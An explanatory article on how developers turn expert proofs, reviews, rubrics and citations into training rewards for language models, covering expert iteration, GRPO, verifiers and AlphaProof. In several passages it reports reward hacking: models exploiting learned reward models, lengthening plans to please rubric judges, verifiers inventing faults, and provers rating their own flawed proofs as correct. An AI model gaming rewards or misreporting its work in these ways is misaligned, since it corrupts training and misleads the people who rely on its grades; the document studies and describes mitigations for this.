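# AI-Generated Research and Expert Review as Training Data, and the Dispute over Researchers' Work

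## What does it mean to use research outputs and expert review as training data?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models, and by 2026 these models produce proofs, research plans and whole papers as well as everyday prose. A person or a piece of software then has to check that work. Companies that build models can train the next model on both the work and the results of the checks, so training data can include a passing grade or a reviewer's comment as well as text for a model to read. Any information that changes a model in training is called a training signal.

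People disagree about whether such data makes models reason better and whether companies obtain it fairly. Both questions come up in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which an international working group wrote and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The group points out that software can check every step of a formal proof (one written in a precise language such as Lean) without human help, which gives developers practically unlimited feedback for training models. It adds that this strategy often rests on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. It also asks that nobody use authors' material as training data without their consent.

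### An invented case

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove that no finite list contains every prime number. The theorem is more than two thousand years old, but here it stands in for a research problem. The model answers with a short proof that takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together, adds one, and concludes that the result is a prime that is not on the list.

A mathematician reviewing a model's proof that there are infinitely many primes finds an error. The proof claims that multiplying the primes on a finite list and adding one always gives a prime, but multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and adding one gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509. She sends the model this counterexample, and it corrects the proof. The new number need not be prime, but it has a prime factor, as every whole number above one does. That factor cannot be on the list, because dividing the new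 number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. She checks the revised proof and accepts it.

Researchers already work roughly this way on current problems. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) presents solutions to selected problems about Banach spaces, which are central to modern analysis. A model generated the proofs essentially by itself, and people then verified and edited them.

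### Learning from text

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict words in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that a better guess becomes more likely. It repeats this over millions of sentences.

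A model at this stage encodes a lot of knowledge but is not very useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on training, gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions usually come in lists. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, which often begins with more imitation, this time of chosen examples that pair instructions with good answers. The repaired proof about primes could be one such answer.

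However, imitation can at best make a model as good as the people it copies, and the model may learn the form of their work without the judgement behind it. Verma trained a model on thousands of examples of experts using a search engine, many of which showed them searching again when the first results were poor. The model wrote tidy queries, got mediocre results, and answered anyway, because it hadn't learned when to search again. A model that imitates proofs could similarly put every "therefore" in the right place without checking that the previous line supports it.

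### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training program changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An attempt, also called a rollout or a sample, is one complete answer, proof or plan. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions.

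In the invented case, the developer might give the model the prime problem eight times. If three proofs are correct and five contain the false step, each correct proof gets a reward of 1 and each faulty one gets 0. The update then makes the choices that led to the correct proofs more likely. The developer doesn't need to show the model a correct proof, as long as the model produces one often enough to be rewarded.

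If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and the model learns nothing. For this reason, developers usually train a model by imitation before they use reinforcement. Problems are most useful for training when they are hard for the model but within reach, which is why, Lambert reports, many developers keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

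A verifier is a program or model that scores attempts by judging whether they are correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic, learned and hybrid verifiers. Symbolic verifiers follow fixed rules to compare a final answer with the known one, run tests on software, or check a formal proof. Learned verifiers include the reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict the score people would give. Hybrids combine the two, for instance by running tests and then using a learned verifier to judge the quality of the explanation.

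People can also supply the judgement. Anthropic's notice on model training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. But no mathematician can read millions of attempts. A reward model trained on a limited number of human verdicts can score many more.

The choice of verifier determines what the model learns. Both versions of the proof about primes reach a true theorem, so a verifier that checked only the conclusion would pass the faulty one. In one of Verma's training runs, the verifier measured something other than what he wanted, and the reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

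### What the exchange leaves behind

The mathematician and the model have produced five items between them, and each could become a different kind of training signal.

| Item | In the invented case | What it could become |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Show that no finite list contains every prime | A task for new attempts, once there is a way to score them |
| The failed attempt | The proof that ends in "a prime that is not on the list" | An example to make less likely, or raw material for practice in repair |
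| The located error | "Is a prime" does not follow; 30,031 is 59 times 509 | A correction, from which a model can learn to find faults |
| The repaired proof | The version that uses a prime factor | A text to imitate |
| The verdict | Fail, then pass | A reward, or an example for training a reward model |

Failed attempts are hard to find. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, note that public collections mostly keep finished proofs and omit the earlier broken drafts, so they made their own from 39,492 correct Lean proofs. They swapped in theorems that almost fit, or blanked out lines and asked a model to fill them, and kept the 260,125 results that the proof checker rejected. They stored each with its error message, an explanation by another model, and the correct proof. A small model repaired 1.1% of broken proofs before training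 on this material and 27.4% afterwards, with one try at each. The test proofs contained the same manufactured kinds of error, however, so some of that gain may disappear on mistakes that arise naturally, such as those in a real exchange between an expert and a model.

Feedback that locates an error also gives a model more information than a verdict alone. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which explores training on written criticism as well as numerical scores, compares a bare statement that a solution is incorrect with a step-by-step critique. In the invented case, a model told only "fail" could change any line of its proof, whereas the factorisation of 30,031 shows which line needs changing.

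The closest published match to the whole exchange is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with a model, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. They used these scores to train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. The verifier's score was then used as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

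The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while making up the faults, so the team also had experts grade its fault-finding. Both the verdict and the located error became training signals, and experts' marks on a sample of proofs later influenced the scoring of many more that no expert had read.

### Four different uses

A company that holds the repaired proof could use it in four different ways, but arguments about "using" mathematicians' work tend not to distinguish them.

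A developer could use research outputs and expert reviews to train a model to imitate their text. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce that wording and way of arguing. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of their training data, and Anthropic says its models do not store text like a database. These are reasonable descriptions of how training works, but they do not rule out a model repeating a source. Anthropic itself lists removing duplicates among the techniques that make a model less likely to reproduce training content.

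A proof and a mathematician's verdict on it could be used to score a model's attempts. A verifier might compare new proofs with the original, or the verdict might help train a reward model. Her judgement would still change the model's weights, even if the model never received a sentence of hers as text to copy.

Testers could use the problem and its repaired proof to evaluate a finished model. They would give the model the problem, compare its answer with the proof, and record the result without changing the model's weights. The test would influence later models only indirectly, through what the developers decide to fix. Once the problem and its solution get into the training data, a good result may show recall instead of skill.

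A model could also read the proof while working on another problem, because a user pasted it in or a search tool found it. The text is then part of the model's input, and the weights do not change. Anthropic's notice, for example, mentions content from web search providers separately from its list of training sources. "Direct access" means that a model or an employee reads a particular user's content while working on a problem. Whether this occurred is a separate question from whether the content had entered training earlier, and the distinction matters in the 2026 disputes with OpenAI. Reading can lead to training later if the company keeps the conversation and its terms allow the use.

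### How expert work reaches a company

There are five main routes.

- Published papers arrive through crawlers, programs that collect web pages: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant sources, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists mathematics sites.
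- Chats and drafts come from researchers who use the products, and according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* the company may train on what individual users share unless they opt out, while it leaves out business content by default.
- Paid work comes from experts whom companies or their contractors engage to write or grade material, and OpenAI reports working with experienced professionals on data that represents real-world knowledge work.
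- Commissioned test problems come from specialists who write or select questions hard enough to measure a model, as with SOOHAK, a mathematician-curated test of research-level mathematics that *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) cites.
- Public corrections of released results are open to anyone who cares to collect them, and in *K2-Horizon* (2026) the developers of a family of open models describe a test, MathErrataBench, that they based on corrections authors had made to their own preprints.

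The same work can enter training data in more than one way. The mathematician in the invented case types her correction into a chat, and a year later she publishes the repaired proof in a paper that a crawler picks up. She could not learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's training summaries whether either copy was used to train a model, because the companies describe their sources there mostly by category and name no individual paper or conversation.

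## How does a checked proof or a reviewer's judgement become a reward?

Before a training program can use a mathematician's judgement that "this step is wrong", a developer has to convert it into a form the program can act on, usually a number and sometimes just a decision to keep or discard an attempt. This is trivial for a formal proof, because the proof checker already returns pass or fail. It is harder for a referee's report or a researcher's sense that an idea is promising, and in those cases developers usually substitute a model's judgement for the person's.

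### Expert iteration

The simplest method needs only a pass or a fail for each attempt. Developers have a model attempt many problems, check every attempt, and train the model to imitate its own successful ones. Then they repeat the cycle with the improved model. Researchers call this expert iteration, although the "expert" need not be a person.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used expert iteration to train a model to write Lean proofs. In each round, the current model searched for proofs of a collection of formal statements, Lean checked the attempts, and the team added the successful ones to the training data. The team then retrained the original model on everything collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version.

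A theorem prover can improve by training on proofs it found itself, provided it has statements of suitably varied difficulty to work on. It proves the easy ones, trains on those proofs, and can then prove some that were previously too hard. Polu and colleagues used this spread of difficulty in place of the well-matched opponent that a Go program has when it plays a copy of itself. Nobody has to write the proofs, but a person or a program has to supply the statements.

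Even automatic checking can take a lot of computing. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), a model wrote 16 proofs of every statement in a large collection, and checking them in Lean took ten hours on 8,000 processors. The researchers kept one correct proof per statement, chosen at random when there were several, so an easy theorem that the model proved 16 times counted no more than a hard one that it proved once. Expert iteration doesn't require access to a model's weights. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), researchers ran eight rounds of it through a service that lets OpenAI's customers train its models further.

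In its plain form, the method learns nothing from failed attempts, which are the majority on hard problems. Polu and colleagues found a use for some failures. Successful searches had often visited intermediate goals without proving them, and the team used these goals to train the model to estimate which goals were worth pursuing.

Failed proofs can also be used to train a model to repair its mistakes. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the model gets its last failed proof back and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its computing budget. The researchers train the model on the successful repairs and on problems it solved on the first try. They collect new repairs every round because a proof that has already gone through two repairs tends to fail differently from a first draft. By contrast, the manufactured errors in Wang and colleagues' collection of broken Lean proofs don't change as the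 model improves.

### Comparing attempts with one another

Expert iteration gives every correct attempt the same weight and never makes a wrong one less likely. Reinforcement learning can push in both directions, and by different amounts. A widely used way to set those amounts is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method they started from trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. Their replacement has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of an attempt measures how far its reward lies above or below that average:

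*advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread, and dividing by it puts different problems on a common scale.

If the model in the invented case makes eight attempts at the prime problem and two pass, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each faulty one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The advantages of the two correct proofs add up to the same amount as those of the six faulty ones, with the opposite sign.

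How much a correct attempt counts relative to a wrong one depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes the formula in terms of *q*, the share of attempts that are correct. For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage is √((1 − *q*)/*q*) for a correct attempt and −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
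|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore produces a large update to the model, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. For eight rewards, some programs divide by seven instead of eight, which makes the advantages in the example +1.62 and −0.54.

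When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, which wastes many attempts on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek's researchers used, all fail only about 4% of the time.

The training program applies the advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in the attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In a faulty proof about primes, the correct instruction to multiply the primes and add one gets the same −0.58 as the false claim that the result is prime. The same instruction gets +1.73 in the successful proofs, so the effects partly offset each other over many attempts.

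Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The method gives no credit for moving a token's probability beyond a set limit. With a 20% limit, for example, raising a token's probability from 0.50 earns no further credit above 0.60. The method also penalises the model for differing too much from a reference copy of itself.

The original formula averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens loses half as much per token as a wrong attempt of 1,000. This favours long wrong attempts over short ones. *OR Else* describes a later correction, Dr. GRPO, for a bias towards longer answers.

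In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for mathematics came from fixed rules. The model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. An equally weighted part of the reward was for using the right layout. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

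### How a checker's mistakes spread

When correct attempts are rare, even a checker with a small error rate can accept as many wrong attempts as right ones. For example, if 100 of 2,000 attempts at hard problems are right, a checker that accepts 95% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones will accept 95 right attempts and 95 wrong ones. Only half of the attempts it accepts are right. If it accepted 1% of the wrong attempts instead, it would accept only 19 of them, and about 83% of the accepted attempts would be right.

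Accepting more of the right attempts would hardly help. Even if the checker accepted all 100 of them, while still passing 5% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are right would rise only from 50% to 51%. Harder problems also need a stricter checker. If just 1% of the 2,000 attempts are right, the checker that passes 1% of wrong attempts accepts 19 right ones and about 20 wrong ones, which brings the share back to roughly half. Research problems presumably have similarly low success rates.

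In expert iteration, half of the training examples would then be faulty proofs that the model learns to copy. In group relative policy optimisation, a faulty proof that passes gets the same advantage as a sound one. The damage is worse if the checker's mistakes are consistent. Suppose it always accepts the false claim that the product of the primes, plus one, is prime. Every attempt that makes this claim earns a reward, so the claim becomes more common and the next round contains more false passes.

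Human checkers make mistakes too. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators judged solutions step by step. The paper also notes that current algorithms treat the reward as fully reliable, even though nobody can guarantee that it is on very complex tasks.

Lean is far stricter, which explains much of its appeal as a source of rewards. Its main weakness is that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

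### Training a verifier on experts' grades

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Language models can read such proofs, but Shao and colleagues observed that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. By the arithmetic above, accepting a flawed proof is the worst kind of mistake a verifier can make. The team therefore trained a dedicated verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 on the proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1.

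The verifier itself learns by reinforcement. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for a grade of 0, 0.5 for a grade of 0.5, and 0 for a grade of 1. The reward is also 0 if its answer does not follow the required format.

The team used the experts' grades for the verifier's fault-finding, again 0, 0.5 or 1, to train a further model, the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. The team then multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

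*verifier's reward = correct layout × closeness to the expert's grade × quality of the criticisms*

Because the terms multiply, a correct grade that rests on an invented fault earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the criticism 0.

The verifier then supplies the reward for a model that writes proofs. The team had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. After each proof the model lists the faults in its own work and grades it, and the reward combines the two:

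*reward = 0.76 × verifier's grade for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment*

The self-assessment score is again the product of two numbers, one for how close the model's grade is to the verifier's and one for how sound the meta-verifier finds the criticisms. The table shows some outcomes, assuming that the layout is right and that the meta-verifier gives an accurate self-assessment full marks.

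| Verifier's grade for the proof | What the model writes about its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grades it 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Grades it 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Grades it 0.5 and names the real errors | 0.62 |
| 0 | Grades it 0 and names the fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| 0 | Grades it 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot prove the theorem thus does better to admit it than to bluff.

As the model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them, so the team automated the grading. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof. When an analysis reported a fault, they ran the meta-verifier on that analysis several times and kept it if a majority of those runs confirmed it. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no verifier run found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from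 the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts' grading entirely.

Repeated runs make the verifier more likely to catch a fault that it detects only some of the time, but they don't help with a fault it never detects. A proof with such a fault gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that grade as if an expert had given it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgement in quality checks, but the verifier could still consistently miss a few kinds of fault despite good overall agreement.

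### Taking rubrics from published papers

A proof is either valid or not, at least in principle, but a research plan can be good or bad in many ways. The obvious test is to carry out the plan, which is slow and expensive, and in medicine may be unethical. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, instead graded plans against rubrics, and they had models extract the rubrics from papers that researchers had already published. The process has three steps:

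1. A model reads a paper and describes up to three insights in it, meaning new ways of reasoning about or solving a problem.
2. For each insight, the model writes a research goal, which describes the situation the researchers faced before they had the insight. It also writes 15 rubric items that any valid plan should satisfy, and a reference plan based on the paper.
3. Another model cuts the 15 items to ten, scores the goal and the rubric for quality, and grades the reference plan against the rubric. It keeps the best of the three candidates, so each paper yields one training problem.

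One of the papers was about the instructions that language models read when they use software tools. The goal extracted from it is to build a system that improves these instructions automatically, using the models' experience with the tools. Some of the ten rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as working without manual intervention, while others add requirements that the goal omits, such as a rule for when to stop editing.

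During training, the model receives the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which training no longer changes, grades the plan. The copy is no more capable than the original, but it has a rubric that the planner is never given, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a good one. For each rubric item, the grader examines the relevant part of the plan and lists any violations of seven general guidelines, which require, among other things, that the plan be specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violations. The score is the share of items satisfied.

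The score then goes into the same advantage formula as before. If four plans for one goal score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are about −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. Partial scores also make it less likely that every plan in a group gets the same score, in which case the model would learn nothing from that group.

Goel and colleagues soon encountered a form of reward hacking in which the plans became much longer. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each rubric item, and language models that act as judges tend to favour longer text anyway. The team put no limit on the model's reasoning but set a strict length limit for the final plan and penalised any plan that exceeded it.

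The rubric comes from a single paper, so it may reward that paper's approach, and a length limit can't fix this. In the example about software tools, one item calls for a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that reached the goal by another sound method would lose a tenth of its score.

### Learning from reviews, citations and ratings

Researchers also record judgements in their ordinary work when they write referee reports, respond to them, and cite some results but not others. Developers can turn each of these into a reward, but what the reward measures depends heavily on the source.

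*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used referees' reports to train a model to review papers. Its dataset contains 184,857 pairs of reviews and authors' replies from three large machine-learning conferences. The model writes a review of each paper, and another model scores how closely that review resembles a human one in meaning. The reward adds points for including the required sections, keeping to a reasonable length, searching the literature once or twice, and citing sources properly. It penalises any reference missing from the model's search record, to discourage invented citations.

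The team left out the referees' final numerical ratings. Those ratings usually come after authors have replied and referees have changed their minds, so they may not match the first review. The similarity score gives a model little credit for finding a real flaw that the human referee missed. A model can earn at most 2 points for resembling the human review, but up to 2.5 for layout, length and use of the search tool.

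A model that has learned to review papers can train another model to write them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes one such pair. CycleReviewer learns to imitate human referees' scores, and its scores then serve as the reward for CycleResearcher, which writes manuscripts. The survey also covers methods that learn from authors' replies. One of these methods counts a referee's comment as constructive if the authors' response shows that it was valid and that they could act on it.

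Citations are a less direct kind of judgement, but they are plentiful. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and year so that neither paper had an advantage from its subject or age. They trained a judge model to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

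The judge then scores new ideas. Another model reads an existing paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. With eight ideas, this takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that wins five of seven gets about 0.71. Tong and colleagues chose comparisons because it is easier to say which of two ideas is better than to score either one alone. But because the judge compares the ideas only with each other, the best of eight weak ideas still gets a positive advantage.

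Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but not that it is correct. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts could not check a proof either. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge ranks a paper on training algorithms above one on generating training data, based partly on a prediction that algorithms will stay relevant for longer. That prediction may be good, but it is about the field and has little to do with the quality of either paper.

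A reward can also be based on one person's taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two doctoral researchers to each rate 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 real requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas for comparison. The team trained a separate reward model for each rater to predict both that rater's scores and their order of preference among the five ideas for a request.

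To train the reward model on the order, the team converts the ratings into shares that add up to 100%. In the simplest version, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become about 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted scores give similar shares. The team then freezes it and uses it to train a smaller model that proposes ideas, with no further ratings from the researcher.

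A frozen reward model is easy to hack because its mistakes go uncorrected while the other model can learn to exploit them. Gu and colleagues therefore have another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before it is scored, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the reward. They also subtract penalties for faults such as inventing gaps in the literature, repackaging old work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out. A general-purpose model determines most of these penalties, so the final reward depends on that model's output as well as the researcher's judgement.

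### What a comment adds to a grade

The rewards described so far mostly reduce a judgement to one number per attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a pass-or-fail reward gives only a single bit of information.

One improvement is to score each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of its method in which a reward model does this, and each token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted rewards for its own step and all later ones. A false step therefore lowers the advantage of the tokens in that step and before it, while later steps are judged on their own scores. A written comment can also suggest a repair. Song and colleagues note that such comments are already plentiful because users often criticise chatbots' answers.

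Song and colleagues let the model revise its answer after a comment, then train it as if the revision had been its first answer. They found that just rewarding correct revisions mainly teaches the model to use comments, which is little help to a user who wants a correct answer straight away and has no comment to offer. In the invented case, the model writes the faulty proof, receives the counterexample 30,031 = 59 × 509, and writes the repaired proof. Training then makes the repaired proof more likely as a response to the original problem alone.

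This requires a change to the advantage formula, so Song and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the first attempts from the reward of each revision. Suppose that two of eight first attempts pass and that, after comments, all eight revisions pass. The mean reward of the first attempts is 0.25, so every revision has an advantage of +0.75. If the program compared the revisions with one another, they would all have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Song and colleagues also propose training the model to predict the comments. The model can then learn to anticipate the objection to a failed attempt even if no correct revision follows.

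In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use feedback on a model's attempt to find the tokens responsible for the error. After the model attempts a problem and receives feedback, the program shows it the problem and the feedback together, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original attempt. Tokens that have become less likely get a negative advantage, and tokens that have become more likely get a positive one.

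Suppose the model first gave the word "prime" a probability of 0.90 in the false claim about the new number, and gives it 0.10 after seeing the factorisation. The advantage of that word is the natural logarithm of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about −2.2. The instruction to multiply the primes and add one still makes sense, so its probability hardly changes and its advantage stays near zero. A bare fail would have given every token in the proof the same negative advantage. If there is no comment, Hübotter and colleagues instead use a successful attempt at the same problem, so that the model can compare its faulty proof with a correct one.

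A wrong comment can do more harm in Hübotter and colleagues' method than in Song and colleagues'. Song and colleagues score each revision they train on, so a misleading comment that leads to a faulty proof does not make that proof more likely. Hübotter and colleagues' method has no such check, because the comment itself determines the advantages. If a reviewer wrongly objected to the repaired proof's correct claim that the new number must have a prime factor, and the model accepted the objection, training would make that step less likely.

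## Does training on a model's own checked results improve its reasoning?

Training a model on its own results clearly helps when a program can check those results. The model solves more problems and needs fewer attempts. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a form of expert iteration in which a model reasons in ordinary prose and is trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

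### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of training a model on its own checked results in formal mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learns to write Lean proofs.

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a short command that changes what remains to be proved, for example by simplifying an expression or splitting a claim into cases. A network with 3 billion weights takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program then tries the proposals in Lean and explores the promising branches, much as a chess program does with moves. Each tactic gets a reward of −1, so short proofs score better than long ones. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the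 part with the longest proof counts, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so the team trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

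Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right on the first try. A mistranslated problem is still a valid training exercise, because AlphaProof tries either to prove or to disprove each statement and Lean checks the result.

A scheduling program prioritises new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It allows more search after a failure, but lowers a problem's priority if attempts keep failing. The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, which make up 90% of each batch, and on human-written steps from Mathlib, which make up the other 10%.

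Hubert and colleagues tested the system on problems they had kept out of training. The computing times below are averages per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
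| 500 days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the test problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trains on these while it continues to attempt the original.

AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 IMO, after experts had translated the problems into Lean. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days for each. Another system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

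The main reinforcement phase took about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. Scores on the unseen problems rose throughout that phase. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. A gain in speed alone would not easily explain this.

### Open provers

Much smaller groups have since trained and released strong provers. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), a model revises its proof until Lean accepts it. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which builds on that model, lists the main results. A version with 8 billion weights solved 84.6% of miniF2F within 32 attempts, more than a DeepSeek prover about 80 times its size. A version with 32 billion weights solved 88.1%, or 90.4% when it could revise its proofs. It also solved 86 problems from the Putnam collection within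 184 attempts each, the best result for an open model at the time. The team generated training problems of gradually increasing difficulty. They also averaged the weights of several models, because training tends to make a model's proofs less varied.

A system can score highly without specialised training on checked proofs. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) used general-purpose models, with no further training, to plan a proof, check the plan, write the Lean code and revise the plan when the code failed. The system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. It also proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, against 8 for the best earlier open system. The general-purpose models had already been through training of their own, so the result is little evidence about the value of checked proofs in general. But it does mean that a developer can't credit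 a prover's score to its specialised training without testing the same model with a better search procedure.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Most of this dispute turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt before training. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average pass@*k* over the ten problems changes as follows.

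| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

The trained model is better for a student who wants one good answer, while the untrained model is better for a mathematician who can check 32 attempts with Lean.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. They compared models before reinforcement learning (base models) and after it on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version, with 128 attempts each.

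With so many attempts, a base model might reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest school-level word problems they had solved in one set. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs are much harder to get right by guessing, since they have to pass a series of tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones on programming too.

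Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not take it beyond the base model's limits. They found that imitation did extend those limits. A small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. If that generalises, the text of an expert's proof could teach a model something that a pass-or-fail grade could not.

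Their evidence has limits. The largest models they tested had 32 billion weights, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. One of their arguments, that base models were already likely to write the trained models' solutions, rests on an analysis of just two problems.

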